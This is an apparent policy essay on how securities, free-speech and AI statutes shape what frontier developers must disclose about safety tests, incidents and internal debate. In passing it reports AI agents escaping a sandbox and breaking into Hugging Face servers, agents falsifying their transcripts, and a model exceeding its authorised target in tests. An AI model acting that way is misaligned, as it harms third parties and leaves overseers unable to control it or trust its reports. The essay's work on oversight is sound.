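Under securities law, whether a statement is misleading depends on how investors would understand it, and they may read a safety statement quite differently from regulators. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a critical commentary on the original filing, describes AI that speeds up AI research as the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. An investor might therefore welcome news that Anthropic has met its threshold for such AI, while a regulator would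 take it as a sign that the company needs stronger safeguards.

*Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing warns that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. A disaster on that scale could ruin the company, so evidence that one was becoming more likely would probably be material to investors, even if the chance was still small.

The gap is wider when the harm would fall on other people. Anthropic's revenue for half a year was $16.3 billion. If one of its agents escaped and did $10 million of damage to a small company, Anthropic could pay for all of it with less than 0.1% of that revenue. Lawsuits or a damaged reputation might still make the incident material, but Anthropic would be the first to judge whether they did. A test might also show that a model gives useful help to someone making a biological weapon. If the developer expected no customers to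 leave and thought nobody could trace an attack to its model, it might see no financial effect to report, even though a safety regulator would want to know the result.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation probably doesn't make every grave safety finding material to a reasonable investor. That status requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Some investors may buy its shares for that reason and care more than usual about safety, but the duty governs how directors run the company. Securities law also applies unevenly to AI developers. Private companies don't file Form 8-Ks, and Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a far larger business, so an incident at DeepMind has to matter to Alphabet's investors.

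A safety statute could keep the test from *Omnicare* and replace the reasonable investor with a reasonable person deciding whether a model is safe to release. A developer that said its model was below a threshold would then have to disclose that its evaluation team had concluded the opposite, even if the disagreement did not affect its share price.

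## When free-speech law stops a regulator from compelling opinions

A safety regulator may want a developer's own opinion of how dangerous a model is, along with the test results behind it. In the United States, a court could strike down a law requiring that opinion, because the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects companies and includes a right not to speak. Courts usually allow laws that make a business disclose plain facts about what it sells, but they are much more suspicious of laws that make it state its views.

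### Three levels of review

When a company challenges a disclosure law, the result depends heavily on how strictly the court reviews it. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three levels of review, two of them named after Supreme Court cases from the 1980s.

| Review | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that make someone convey a particular message | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
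| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, while most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer* review.

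Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device. His advertisement promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio reprimanded him, partly for that omission. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld that part of the reprimand. It reasoned that the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly because the information is valuable to consumers, so a business has only a "minimal" interest in withholding facts about its services.

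In *Zauderer*, the Court described the required information as "purely factual and uncontroversial", and judges have disagreed about the meaning of "uncontroversial" ever since. *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called *NIFLA*, concerned a California law that required licensed crisis pregnancy centres, which oppose abortion, to post a state-written notice about free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Stenz (2019) explains in *The Demise of Zauderer* that other courts had looked only at whether the required statement was true.

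Lower courts have since extended the idea from politics to science, but inconsistently. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's required warning about radiation from mobile phones, even though people disagreed about the danger. But courts have struck down required cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disputed the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about the dangers of AI, so courts would probably strike down a state law that required developers to label their models a threat to humanity.

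### Two laws that required opinions

In August and September 2024, the same three Ninth Circuit judges blocked parts of two California laws on online services. Judge Milan Smith wrote both opinions. The rulings were preliminary, and in each the judges concluded that the companies would probably win.

The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act applied to online services that children were likely to use. Before offering a new product, a company had to report whether the product's design could harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce any risk it found. The state's attorney general could demand the reports, which would stay confidential.

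In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), Smith reasoned that a company can't estimate the chance that children will see harmful material without deciding what is harmful. If a student looks up eating disorders for a school project and then sees more material on the subject, the company has to form an opinion about that material and act on it. Smith thought this made companies censors for the state. He applied strict scrutiny and found that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer voluntary content filters. The Ninth Circuit noted in a 2026 opinion that the injunction against the reports remains in force.

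AB 587 required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they moderated content. X Corp., the owner of the platform formerly called Twitter, objected to having to say whether and how it defined six categories, including hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference. The trial judge upheld the reporting requirement under *Zauderer*. On appeal, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Smith disagreed. He accepted that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech, but considered its opinions about those policies and its reasons for adopting them "different in character and kind". The reports would reveal, for instance, whether a company regarded posts about election fraud as misinformation.

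Smith suggested that California might instead require a sample of removed posts, without making the company explain why it removed them, though he didn't decide whether that would be constitutional. Requiring a sample of a model's transcripts would be similar. But the ruling also blocked a requirement to report how many posts a company had flagged in each category. Although those numbers are facts, the ruling treated them like the law's other required disclosures because they were sorted into the same contested categories.

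The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), thought the court had taken a different approach from the Supreme Court, which seemed to be moving towards treating all compelled corporate speech as commercial. If the Supreme Court adopts that view, legislatures will have more room to compel corporate speech than Smith's opinions give them.

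Under *Sears*, freedom-of-information law requires an agency to release its reasons for a final action but lets it withhold the advice that came before. But in *X Corp.*, Smith gave strong protection to a company's official reasons, so a statute modeled on *Sears* that made developers publish their reasons for releasing a model might be open to challenge. The subject seems to matter a lot, though. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, courts have applied *Zauderer* to a securities rule that made companies disclose why they bought back their own shares. Reasons for releasing a model seem closer to reasons for a share buyback than to a position on hate speech, at least while AI safety is less of a partisan issue.

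### xAI's suit over training data

The Ninth Circuit now has to decide how these rules apply to an AI law. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering twelve topics such as its sources, its approximate size and whether it includes personal information. xAI sued around the time the law took effect in January 2026. It moved to block the law, arguing that it violates free-speech protections and the constitutional ban on taking property without compensation.

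Judge Jesus Bernal denied the motion in March. In the excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models, and he was inclined to think them factual and uncontroversial. But he doubted that *Zauderer* applied to disclosures so far removed from misleading advertising, so he used the stricter *Central Hudson* test. He concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning, because evidence might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that the law required more than it needed to.

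A facts-only rule could fail for the same reason. Under *Central Hudson*, a state has to justify each kind of fact it demands, so a legislature that wanted developers to publish every evaluation log would need to explain who would use the logs and how.

On November 18, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal, and the court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). California argues that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California in a brief arguing that the public needs to know more about how companies build AI systems, as described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

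The ruling could affect SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to publish information about how they assess and reduce risks. Sokhansanj and Arnold discuss both laws but mention no suit against either as of June 2026. Nobody seems to have challenged SB 53 on free-speech grounds since then. New York is outside the Ninth Circuit, so its courts wouldn't have to follow the decision.

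### A score, a timeline and a risk estimate

Test scores should be the easiest disclosure for a state to require. If a developer had to report that a model had completed 60 of 100 hacking tasks, it would be stating only what it had measured. In *NetChoice*, Smith contrasted the reports on children with a privacy rule that makes some companies count their customers' requests to delete personal data. He called those counts "purely factual information". A developer could cite the glyphosate cases and object that experts dispute whether hacking tests predict real attacks. But reporting the score wouldn't require the developer to say that the model is dangerous, and the developer could publish its own explanation beside it. The statute's wording would matter more, since a required score for "misinformation" would raise the problem that led the court to reject the figures in *X Corp.* The developer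 would have to accept or supply a contested definition before it could count anything.

An incident timeline is also mostly factual. The June 27 entry is probably less of a problem under free-speech law than under FOIA's Exemption 5, since OpenAI would be reporting what its on-call staff advised without having to say whether that advice was right. A required statement of the incident's causes would involve more judgment.

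A timeline is less clearly commercial speech. Bernal argued that training-data summaries inform people who might use a model. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing, and the people with most reason to want the timeline include victims who may never have bought anything from OpenAI. California could answer that customers also want to know whether a company can control its agents. If a court disagreed, even a purely factual timeline might have to survive strict scrutiny. The state would at least have a stronger interest than satisfying consumers' curiosity, because the facts could help prevent another attack.

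Requiring a risk estimate is much more doubtful. If a law made a developer state the probability that its model would help somebody build a biological weapon, the answer would be an opinion, perhaps with little evidence behind it. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts rather than judgments. A legislature that followed this advice strictly couldn't require threshold determinations.

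In *NetChoice*, Judge Smith wrote that a law making businesses measure and disclose "certain types of risks potentially created by their services might not create a problem". He objected to the children's law because the risk it covered was exposure to speech the state disfavoured. The chance that an agent will escape from a sandbox has nothing to do with anybody's views. The chance that a chatbot will explain how to grow a pathogen is a closer case, because the harm would come through text and a developer could argue that the state was making it judge the content of speech. A court may well distinguish weapons instructions from posts about eating disorders, but Smith's sentence was a passing remark and he didn't say which risks he meant.

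Defenders of required risk estimates can also argue that risk assessment is routine. Privacy World's *Are Data Practice Risk Assessments at Risk in the US* (2024) reports that 18 of 20 state privacy laws require assessments of high-risk data processing. In *NetChoice*, an outside group warned that a ruling against California would threaten such requirements nationwide. Smith called the concern misguided because the children's law was so different. A common requirement can still be unconstitutional, but judges have good reason to avoid a rule that would undo a large part of ordinary regulation. They would find it easier to uphold a requirement to estimate risk by a set method, as many engineering assessments do, than a requirement that a company say how worried it is.

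The state could also argue that commercial speech gets less protection. This helps only if the estimate is commercial speech, and Smith held that earning money from a service doesn't by itself make a company's opinions about it commercial. The argument works better for safety claims that a developer chooses to make when selling its products. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so a rule like the one in *Omnicare* would probably survive a First Amendment challenge when applied to those claims, but it wouldn't cover a developer that said nothing.

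A legislature could avoid some of these difficulties by regulating conduct. Suppose a state barred companies from releasing any model that passed a specified hacking test unless they had added certain safeguards. To comply, a developer would have to determine in writing whether its model was covered. Courts are more lenient when a law compels speech only incidentally to a rule about conduct. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Assessing Commercial Disclosure*, regulating speech and regulating conduct can be hard to tell apart, and the Supreme Court hasn't often upheld laws on this basis. California made a version of this argument in *NetChoice* and lost because the report requirement mainly compelled speech.

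### Minutes and other existing records

A regulator may have less trouble getting the minutes of an internal debate than getting a new risk estimate, even though the minutes contain a lot of opinion. The staff have already stated their views, and the company only has to hand over the record, without endorsing anything in it. Courts routinely enforce subpoenas for emails full of opinions, and the Supreme Court enforced one for recordings of President Nixon's conversations. The two laws blocked in 2024 required companies to write reports on subjects the state had chosen, and neither case involved a subpoena.

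This distinction has limits. In *X Corp.*, California argued that companies had to report only positions they already held, and Smith found this immaterial, or at least not decisive. A law requiring every developer to file the minutes of every safety meeting would be more like those reports than like a subpoena, and a state would struggle to defend it as narrowly tailored. A subpoena for messages about the June 27 alert concerns one incident, and a judge can narrow it further. Free-speech law therefore seems to favour routine filings that are mostly factual, with access to internal debate limited to specific investigations.

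Keeping a report confidential doesn't take it outside the First Amendment. California stressed that the public wouldn't see the reports on children, but Smith replied that free-speech law can apply even when the government is the only reader. He accepted that confidentiality might lighten the burden on companies, but noted that it also made the reports less useful for informing the public. That drawback matters less if a report is meant for a safety regulator to act on.

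Confidentiality could still hurt the state's case in another way. Bernal treated training-data summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose a model, and a report that customers can't read doesn't help them choose. A state that collected risk estimates confidentially might therefore face strict scrutiny. It would then have to show that preventing serious harm is a compelling interest and that the regulator couldn't do its job with the test results alone.

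## What AI laws require developers to disclose and let them withhold

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report on catastrophic risks and serious incidents, and the European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act. None of these laws lists internal deliberation among the things a developer may withhold. The state laws rarely require developers to disclose it, because they mostly require summaries, which can omit facts as easily as arguments.

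### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in effect since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A company that built a dangerous model with less computing power could fall outside the law, so the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

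The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model escaping control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision.

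Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage these risks. It must cover the thresholds they use, how they review test results before releasing a model, and how they respond to incidents. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This resembles the rule in *Sears*, because the company must give its official reasons for a decision but not the advice it received beforehand.

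Large developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model or a substantially modified one. The report has to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else the company did to follow its framework. A system card can serve as the report. The law doesn't expressly require individual scores, transcripts or a description of how the company set up its tests. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer could publish a detailed table of scores or only a paragraph saying it found no serious risk.

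A company doesn't need a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They send it every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

A quarterly summary may arrive too late to be of much use. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, point out that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them publicly. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. A company could start using such a model and release it between two summaries. The guide recommends a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more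 capable or riskier model internally, including an argument for why that use is safe. The regulator would then get the company's reasoning as well as its results.

### Four items about an incident

Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

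The reporting form has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The law doesn't require logs, a cause or an account of how staff responded. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

Few events meet the definition. Three of its four categories require an actual injury or death, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

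The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, so it could probably qualify only as deception. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of their transcripts, and the benchmark was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI could argue that small-scale falsification didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. A developer that took that view of a similar event wouldn't report even the date. As under the SEC's rule on cyberattacks, the duty to disclose facts depends on an opinion the company forms first.

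Even when an event clearly qualifies, the developer's report might contain very little information. A developer could write that its agents had broken into another company's servers without mentioning that staff had received an alert weeks earlier. The Carnegie study *Trust but Verify* concludes that California will need to ensure the government gets sufficient information about serious incidents. Requiring a timeline would help much more than requiring a longer description, because a company has less freedom to decide what belongs in a timeline.

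### Redactions and public access

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish only when necessary to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or to comply with another law. Keeping staff candid isn't a permitted reason, so a developer couldn't redact an engineer's objection from its transparency report on that ground. But it has little reason to include the objection, because the law requires only a summary.

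The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the unredacted original for five years. The description works a little like a Vaughn index, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to routinely compare the description with the original. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

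Members of the public can't use California's public-records law to get incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use or whistleblowers' reports. The legislature justified the exemption by arguing that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and didn't mention candour. But the exemption covers each report as a whole, so an incident's date stays secret even if releasing it wouldn't help an attacker. Under the federal segregability rule, an agency would probably have to release the date.

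State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. CalMatters (2025) notes that even these recipients may get versions with alleged trade secrets removed. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

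### How internal debate can still reach the state

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

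Suppose a developer announced that its new model posed no catastrophic risk, and the attorney general learned that the developer's evaluation team had concluded the opposite. The developer could answer that its executives had considered the team's view and reasonably rejected it. To prove that, it would probably have to produce the messages and minutes it had hoped to keep private. The attorney general could also demand them, because SB 53 leaves the state's other legal powers in place and creates no privilege for deliberation. A legislature that added a facts-only rule to SB 53 would have to decide whether a developer could claim good faith while withholding evidence of what it believed.

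The penalty for a large developer is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The same maximum applies when a developer fails to report an incident or to follow its own framework. A developer can reduce its risk of a penalty by writing a vague framework that is hard to violate.

Staff can also take some internal disputes to the government. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the attorney general or a federal authority. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An ordinary disagreement about test design wouldn't meet this standard. The protection doesn't distinguish facts from opinions, so an engineer whose report does meet it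 could presumably describe advice that managers had rejected.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and share the concerns they receive with officers and directors at least quarterly. This makes it harder for directors to claim ignorance later and creates a record that an investigator could request.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of California's SB 53, including its definition of an incident, the four items for reporting one, and the grounds for redaction. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also follows SB 53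 closely but adds outside audits. Its framework and audit duties start a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
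| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| First yearly report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, so a company can't postpone its report by putting off a formal decision. But this shorter deadline applies to the same small set of events as California's. The alert that OpenAI's staff received on June 27 probably wouldn't have started the 72 hours.

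New York's more useful addition may be a power to make rules. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can consider requiring more reporting if this would help safety and transparency. One example in the act is information after a critical safety incident. The office could presumably ask for a timeline, logs and a list of repairs without another statute, although a demand for the developer's opinions might face a free-speech challenge. Unlike the other two laws, the act has no section protecting whistleblowers.

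Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Each large developer will choose and pay an auditor to check whether it follows the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. For security, the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises.

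An auditor would probably have to read some internal debate. A framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model, and confirming that a review happened is difficult without minutes or messages from it. The auditor must also assess whether the company has given the senior staff in charge enough power to do their jobs. Evidence that nobody ever acts on a safety manager's objections would be relevant, and it would consist largely of opinions.

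The auditor would do some of the work of a special master by reading sensitive material that the regulator doesn't see. But a court appoints a special master, while the developer chooses its auditor and could hire a different one the following year. The state gets the audit report with the developer's redactions, and the developer must publish that version and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. If the auditor's working papers reach the state, they are exempt from Illinois's freedom-of-information law.

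### Reasons and results in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, and to report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign.

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must give a detailed justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable and identify the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. It must also describe how the developer decided to go ahead. The state laws don't require any of this for a particular model.

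The chapter also requires developers to report results in enough detail for an outsider to interpret them. For each relevant evaluation, the developer provides at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, along with any transcripts that materially affected its understanding of a risk. This sensibly addresses the problem in *Montrose*, where a selection of facts revealed what staff considered important. The AI Office gets both the transcripts that influenced the company and some that the company didn't choose, and it can ask for more random samples.

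The Code also requires more detailed incident reports than California does. They must cover the chain of events, the response, and an analysis of the root cause. A developer that reported an escape from a sandbox would therefore need to explain why it happened. If staff had seen an earlier warning, leaving it out would be harder to defend than under California's law, which requires a short statement.

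A developer can describe how it reached a decision without disclosing the debate behind it. For example, it could say that its safety committee approved a release after reviewing the tests, without mentioning that two members objected. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Code lets developers define what information is relevant and how to describe it, so a company can meet the requirements while disclosing little, and proposes a public list of the points at which developers must explain their judgments.

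The Commission can challenge what a developer first submits. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand the documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself, and Article 93 lets it request corrective measures, including restrictions on a model's sale.

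Article 91 has no exception for opinions or drafts. If the Commission doubted a developer's justification for releasing a model, it could presumably ask for the minutes of the meeting where the developer approved the release. It would have to state the purpose of the request and specify what it wanted, so a general demand for every safety discussion would be hard to justify.

Article 78 of the Act requires officials who receive information to keep it confidential and, in particular, to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. It limits what they can reveal to others, but doesn't give a company a general right to refuse the Commission's request. A facts-only rule would keep deliberation from the regulator as well. The European approach makes more sense if engineers mainly fear publicity, but it won't reassure those who fear that the regulator will use their words against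 the company.

### Federal bills and the British gap

Congress hasn't passed a comparable law. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three state laws as essentially a national framework even without federal action. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a more demanding bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing their most advanced systems. The department could ask for code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), which would give the government much more technical evidence than SB 53 does. The bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it when the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

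The federal government has also tried to limit state regulation. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal state statutes by itself, but Congress could override them.

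The states have prepared for federal incident reporting in different ways. California can let developers follow a federal standard that is substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, even if California then receives no reports, which could leave its regulator knowing less about an incident. New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if that standard also required comparable independent audits.

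Britain has no law specifically for frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute tests models with developers' voluntary cooperation, and Martino Lena notes that Anthropic didn't give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, lists ten gaps in British oversight, including no requirement for safety evidence before a model's release, no mandatory incident reporting and no independent checks on developers' claims.

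The committee also warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when the institute and a company reach different conclusions about a model's safety. Scores alone may not resolve such a dispute, since both sides could accept the scores but interpret them differently. The government would need to know the company's reasons, though not necessarily every argument among its staff.

Before its hearings, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggested a wider definition of a serious incident than the American states use. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) proposes asking companies whether they would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised replication and evidence that human control may be failing, none of which requires an injury. A law with that definition would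 very likely have covered the agents' escape from OpenAI's sandbox in July.

### Who sees what

The table compares what outsiders get under each regime once its duties are in force. A court or an investigator may be able to obtain more under other laws.

| Regime | Test results | Incident facts | Reasoning | Internal debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Public: summaries | State: a short statement | Public: reasons for changes to the framework | State: only through an investigation or a whistleblower |
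| New York | Public: summaries | State: a short statement, and more if new rules require it | Public: reasons for changes to the framework | State: only through an investigation |
| Illinois | Public: summaries; auditor: whatever the audit needs | State: a short statement | Public: reasons for changes to the framework; auditor: reasons for breaches of the rules | Auditor: whatever the audit needs; state: only through an investigation or a whistleblower |
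| EU Act and Code | Commission: detailed results and samples | Commission: events and causes | Commission: justification for accepting the risks | Commission: on request, if needed to assess compliance |
| US federal law | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty |
| United Kingdom | Institute: what developers volunteer | Institute: what developers volunteer | Institute: what developers volunteer | Institute: what developers volunteer |

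## Evaluation results and the judgments inside developers' published reports

The state laws let developers summarise their tests, so what the public learns still depends largely on what companies choose to put in their reports. Those reports began as much shorter documents called model cards. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers release a card with each machine-learning model, giving the model's intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people. A buyer could use the card to check whether a face-analysis tool made more mistakes on older faces than on younger ones.

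System cards address a harder question, whether a model is too dangerous to release, and risk reports argue it at length. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its argument in eight numbered claims. One is that the expected harm from known misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) is low. No test can measure this harm directly, so Anthropic has to infer it from many results and from assumptions about how models behave when nobody is testing them. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the company's report at 186 pages and welcomes how much Anthropic disclosed voluntarily, presuming that it isn't silently leaving out the worst.

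### From a transcript to a release decision

Suppose a developer announces that its model solved 60 of 100 hacking tasks and is below the company's danger threshold. That statement depends on several choices, which a precise number can make hard to see.

| Layer | Example | Where judgment enters |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Staff give the model tools, a time limit and some number of attempts | How hard to try to draw out the ability |
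| Transcript | The model's commands and outputs | Very little, if the record is complete and genuine |
| Scoring rule | A task counts as solved if the model reads a hidden file | What counts as success |
| Score | 60 out of 100 | None, once the rule is fixed |
| Comparison with a threshold | The threshold is the ability to break into a well-defended company | Whether the tasks are a good proxy for that ability |
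| Risk conclusion | The risk is low, given the safeguards | How likely and how bad the harm would be |
| Release decision | The model goes on sale next week | Whether the benefits justify the risk |

Effort and scoring rules involve choices, but staff can record those choices, and anyone who applies the same rule to the same transcripts should get the same score. The D.C. Circuit regarded similar choices as technical when it refused to protect the government's land database from disclosure. On the items further down the table, two careful people can accept every number and still disagree.

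Elicitation, developers' term for the effort to draw out a model's abilities, can greatly change a score. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. A developer could truthfully report either figure, but the second is often a better measure of the danger, since an attacker can usually try again. Even an authentic log may record a test that made little effort to draw out the ability, so a regulator needs to know what tools, time and attempts the model had, as well as its results.

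Risk conclusions can change even when the evidence doesn't. In the August report, Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings while writing that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It did so to reflect uncertainty and had no new evidence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That seems reasonable, but an outsider could not have predicted the change from the test results alone, and might have assumed from the new rating alone that a test had gone badly.

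### How OpenAI counts a refusal

For some requests that could help either a researcher or an attacker, OpenAI trains its models to refuse or to leave out the dangerous part of the answer. This makes capability tests harder to score, because a model may know the answer to a question it refuses. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026), OpenAI says it uses probes to identify refusals and counts each one as a success. It calls the result a "conservative upper bound" on performance and says it did the same in earlier cards.

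In a hypothetical example of how much the rule can matter, two models each get 100 questions about dangerous biology, and the newer one refuses twice as often.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / refused | 60 / 20 / 20 | 45 / 15 / 40 |
| Score if refusals count as failures | 60% | 45% |
| Score if refusals are left out | 75% | 75% |
| Score if refusals count as successes | 80% | 85% |

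The newer model looks less capable, equally capable or more capable on the same transcripts, depending on the rule for scoring refusals. OpenAI's rule, under which refusals raise the score, works well for judging whether a model might be dangerous, because if even the inflated score is reassuring, refusals can't be hiding a problem. It is much less suitable for measuring progress between models, because a model that only refuses more often will appear more capable.

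The bound corrects only for refusals that the probes detect, so a vague answer that they miss would presumably count as a failure. It also doesn't correct for weak elicitation, so a model that ran out of time could be more capable than its "upper bound" suggests. A disclosure rule could address most of these problems by requiring separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, along with the test conditions. Readers could then calculate whichever score they needed, and OpenAI wouldn't have to disclose any discussion of why it chose its own score.

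OpenAI had to explain its figures on Astra's behaviour as well as report them. Its launch announcement described a new test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards. Astra did so in 0% of cases.

OpenAI revised the alignment section of its system card on September 9, six days after publishing the card. According to the change log, the company clarified which tests it had built after training, and how a "honeypot" test, which gives a model a chance to misbehave, related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also added that not observing failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

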